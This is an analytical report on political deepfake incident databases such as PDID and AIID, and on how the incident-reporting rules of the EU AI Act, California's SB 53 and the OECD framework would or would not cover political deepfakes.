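Records of real political deepfakes give lawmakers evidence about who makes the fakes, what they show and which remedies might suit them. This supports collecting records of AI incidents in general, but it gives less support to the reporting duties that lawmakers have written so far. Those duties fall on companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, whereas a political deepfake usually comes from someone using a working tool as intended, and its harm is hard to prove.

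### What regulators could learn from recorded cases

Kristian Hammond, whose centre gave PDID's founders their award, made the basic argument in Northwestern University's announcement. He said policymakers who can see actual cases can respond with real solutions instead of acting on "vague concerns that result in unfocused rules and off point regulations".

Most of the deepfakes in the PDID sample that Wack and colleagues studied were unrealistic, so a broad law written with forged confessions in mind could apply mainly to jokes and flattery. The team recommends detection tools and quick debunking for realistic attacks, and education about propaganda for realistic flattery. They warn that a single policy against all deepfakes could treat satire like a malicious attack by a foreign actor and infringe on legitimate political expression. Their sample was small, but this argument only requires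 unrealistic fakes to be common.

Walker and colleagues, who founded PDID, also hoped to test remedies. They ask whether watermarks make deepfakes easier to detect or slow their spread, and whether transparency requirements, incident reporting, fact-checking or audits can reduce the harm or make the public more resilient.

PDID has some of the necessary data, since its coders record watermarks, labels, views and shares. But comparing labelled fakes with unlabelled ones could mislead, because people who label their fakes may have different aims and audiences. Researchers could run a better test if a rule took effect on a known date, by comparing fakes from before and after it. They would need a collection whose search methods stayed the same throughout, and PDID's methods have changed.

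Reporting systems also differ in what they cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares design choices such as thresholds for mandatory reports, voluntary channels and the treatment of near misses. Its opening examples include a $25.6 million financial scam. Investigators can document that kind of loss, but political deepfakes seldom leave such clear evidence.

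### Harm that nobody can trace to one fake

If a reporting rule is based on harm, someone has to connect the harm to an event. Walker and colleagues doubted that analysts could often do this for political misinformation, partly because the same message may affect people differently depending on their region or digital literacy.

Research on elections supports their doubts. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a briefing from the parliamentary research service of New South Wales, Australia, summarises a 2024 study of reported deepfakes in 11 countries. The study found that none had a decisive effect on an election, but there were signs of weakened trust in information, politics and the media. The Australian Electoral Commission also knows of no evidence that AI content has decided an election. Roth and Gotsis point out that voters may not know what influenced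 them, so even a survey might not settle the question.

Atherton (2025) answers this objection in *AI Incident Roundup*, the AIID's newsletter, for February and March 2025, arguing that researchers who play down AI's effect on elections may be using "an overly narrow causal framing". A single fake may not sway an election, but the operations that produce such fakes can have cumulative effects. The AIID's Incident 929, for example, covers several Russian disinformation campaigns that reportedly disrupted the German federal elections.

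This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would ignore fakes that did not change a result. However, Atherton does not measure the accumulated effect, and counting the entries in a database cannot measure it either. A thousand fakes that hardly anyone saw might together have less effect than one that many people believed.

We have better evidence that fakes harm the people they depict. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the reputations of innocent politicians. Fact-checks by journalists greatly reduced or eliminated the damage, which is a practical reason to report such fakes quickly. A record of a realistic attack therefore documents something that can hurt its target, even if nobody can show that it changed any votes.

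Ireland's 2025 presidential election shows how a report can help without proof of harm. Fake news broadcasts showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and said the election was off and another candidate had won by default. Connolly reported the fakes to the platforms and complained to the Electoral Commission, after which some platforms removed them. She made a public statement on 22 October, two days before the vote. European and Californian rules generally allow 15 days for reporting, so a report filed at the deadline would have arrived well after the election, which Connolly won.

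### Cases that never reach the news

Collections based on press coverage also miss cases, as the AIID's editors acknowledge. Atherton writes that journalism does not always make clear what kinds of harm are occurring or how much of each there is. Cases in the news tend to involve prominent people and companies, although fraudsters also target small businesses. In the two months the newsletter covers, the editors added almost a hundred incidents, including some from earlier years that they had missed. One of these, about deepfake pornography of Italy's Giorgia Meloni, is dated 1 January 2020.

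A press-based count of deepfakes can also fall because journalists lose interest, even if people keep making as many as before. A regulator relying on that count might wrongly conclude that the problem was fading. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 are unavailable because news coverage declined notably.

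Supporters of incident reporting can argue that if newspapers miss cases, a channel open to targets, platforms and the public should find some of them. Walker and colleagues wanted public reporting in PDID partly to draw attention to incidents that might otherwise go unnoticed.

But voluntary reports would have their own biases. A senator has staff to watch for fakes and report them, while a candidate for town council may have nobody. Campaigns could also flood a public reporting system with complaints about their opponents' satire, so the people running it would need to check the reports.

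### What a count leaves out

A count of deepfakes gives no rate unless ordinary posts are counted too. Livernoche and colleagues collected both, so they could measure a rate for the Canadian federal election of 28 April 2025. They gathered 187,778 election-related posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit, covering 24 to 29 April, and ran the images through a detector they had trained on more than five million real and synthetic images.

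The detector classed 5.86% of the images, about 11,000, as deepfakes. The share was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. The six-day total is about five times the 2,201 deepfakes that Roth and Gotsis found in PDID in April 2026. The two figures cover different material, since the Canadian total includes non-political images and simple logo edits, but the comparison still shows how little of the synthetic material online a hand-coded database can cover.

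Most of the Canadian deepfakes reached few people. Deepfakes received 0.52% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.12%. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes usually had modest followings. Images that imitated news or real events were less common, but they drew more views than most other political categories. Benign and non-political images together made up 49.41% of the detected deepfakes, although the study describes them as "most".

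The detector had clear limits. In a test on 1,057 real images and 163 fakes from the same social media data, it correctly classified 99.2% of the real images but only 77.9% of the fakes. These error rates allow a rough correction. If *p* is the true share of deepfakes, the detector should flag 77.9% of them and 0.8% of everything else:

0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.0586

This gives a true share of about 6.6%, slightly above the published figure. It also implies that about one in eight flagged images was real, because a low error rate still produces many false alarms when most images are real. The correction is approximate because the test included only 163 fakes. The study also excluded reposts and X accounts with fewer than 100 followers, and its rate covers only posts with images.

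A prevalence rate can show that deepfakes were a small part of what people saw, but it doesn't identify a campaign that forged an opponent's confession or record how the opponent responded. A case database can supply those details. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the main threat comes from targeted, credible fabrications, not from a flood of deepfakes. If they are right, a reporting system should concentrate on a small number of serious cases and leave measuring prevalence to studies like theirs.

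### Which deepfakes the reporting rules cover

In 2023, Walker and colleagues predicted that reporting duties might cover incidents caused by companies' products and services but miss hostile actors and private individuals. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and California's *SB 53* now impose such duties. The OECD has also published a voluntary framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The two laws and the framework treat political deepfakes very differently.

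| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers must; members of the public may | Anyone may |
| What triggers a report? | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system | A critical safety incident | An AI incident or hazard |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | None |
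| Would a political deepfake qualify? | Rarely | Almost never | Often, if it used AI and caused or could plausibly cause harm |

#### The EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current definitions. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
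- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A campaign that makes a fake with an ordinary image generator would be a "deployer" (a user of the system) under the Act, so Article 73 would not require it to report. An anonymous person making fakes as a hobby would not be a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

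The company that offers the generator is a "provider", but it would have to report only if the system were high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. However, the provider's instructions and promotional material determine a system's intended purpose, and companies do not normally offer general image generators for swaying voters. The duty could apply to a firm that sells a tool designed to influence votes, or to a campaign that built one for itself. Even then, the provider would have to link the fake to one of the listed harms, most plausibly a breach of fundamental rights.

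The Act's timetable further limits the reporting duty. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty has little practical effect until those rules apply. After that, some providers, including many companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities.

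EU law deals with deepfakes more directly through other rules. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Act's transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking synthetic content. A new ban took effect the same day on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to conditions for general tools that have adequate safeguards.

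The marking rule might help answer the founders' question about watermarks, since researchers can compare fakes from before and after it takes effect. PDID's cases are mainly American, so they would be useful for this comparison only if companies also marked content made outside the EU.

#### California

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among these incidents a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

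*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime committed autonomously by AI, or loss of control. A fake like the Pentagon explosion image would probably not qualify even if it caused that much damage, because a person using an image generator to deceive the public does not fit any of those categories.

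Members of the public can also submit reports, but the incident must meet the same definition. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so researchers could not routinely use them to fill gaps in PDID or the AIID.

#### The OECD framework

The OECD framework is a much better fit. OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists it as non-binding, but Perset and colleagues designed it as a basis for both voluntary and mandatory systems. It has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory:

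- a title
- a description of the incident
- the AI system's connection to it
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

Someone reporting a political deepfake could, for example, select "intentional misuse" and reputational harm, and link the incident to electoral systems. They could report a hazard instead of an incident. Naming the AI system is optional, which helps when the software used to make a fake is unknown.

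PDID has fields for how many people saw a fake and whether the person sharing it presented it as real. The OECD framework has no dedicated fields for either, but national authorities could add them, since the framework allows local changes. The OECD team chose the framework's fields by comparing four existing schemes, including the AIID and the OECD's own monitor, but not PDID.

### Official use of PDID

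The clearest official use of PDID is the New South Wales briefing. Roth and Gotsis cited the founders' paper and also searched the database on 20 April 2026, filtering the records to count deepfakes and looking for Australian examples. They used the classification by Wack and colleagues to explain the kinds of political deepfake to members of parliament.

The search found one Australian case, an image of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament. The image had been altered to make Purcell's clothing more revealing and enlarge Purcell's breasts before a media outlet published it. Roth and Gotsis then listed Australian fakes that the press had reported but the database lacked. These included a 2020 video of Annastacia Palaszczuk, then premier of Queensland, talking about the state's "massive debt", and a video of Peter Dutton, the federal opposition leader, dancing in support of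 nuclear power.

Roth and Gotsis warn that PDID probably understates the number of political deepfakes online. The key points at the front of the briefing omit this warning and report 2,201 "global incidents" since 2017. A hurried reader could take this for a worldwide total, but the database mainly covers the United States. PDID had 114 incidents at its launch in January 2024, and wider searches may explain much of the rise.

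New South Wales introduced its ban on publishing deepfakes during election periods in March 2026. The briefing appeared in April, too late to influence the law. No law or regulator's decision is known to rely on PDID. Roth and Gotsis expect the state's 2027 election to show how the ban works in practice. To judge the ban's effect, researchers would need a much fuller collection of Australian fakes from before and after March 2026 than PDID had in April.
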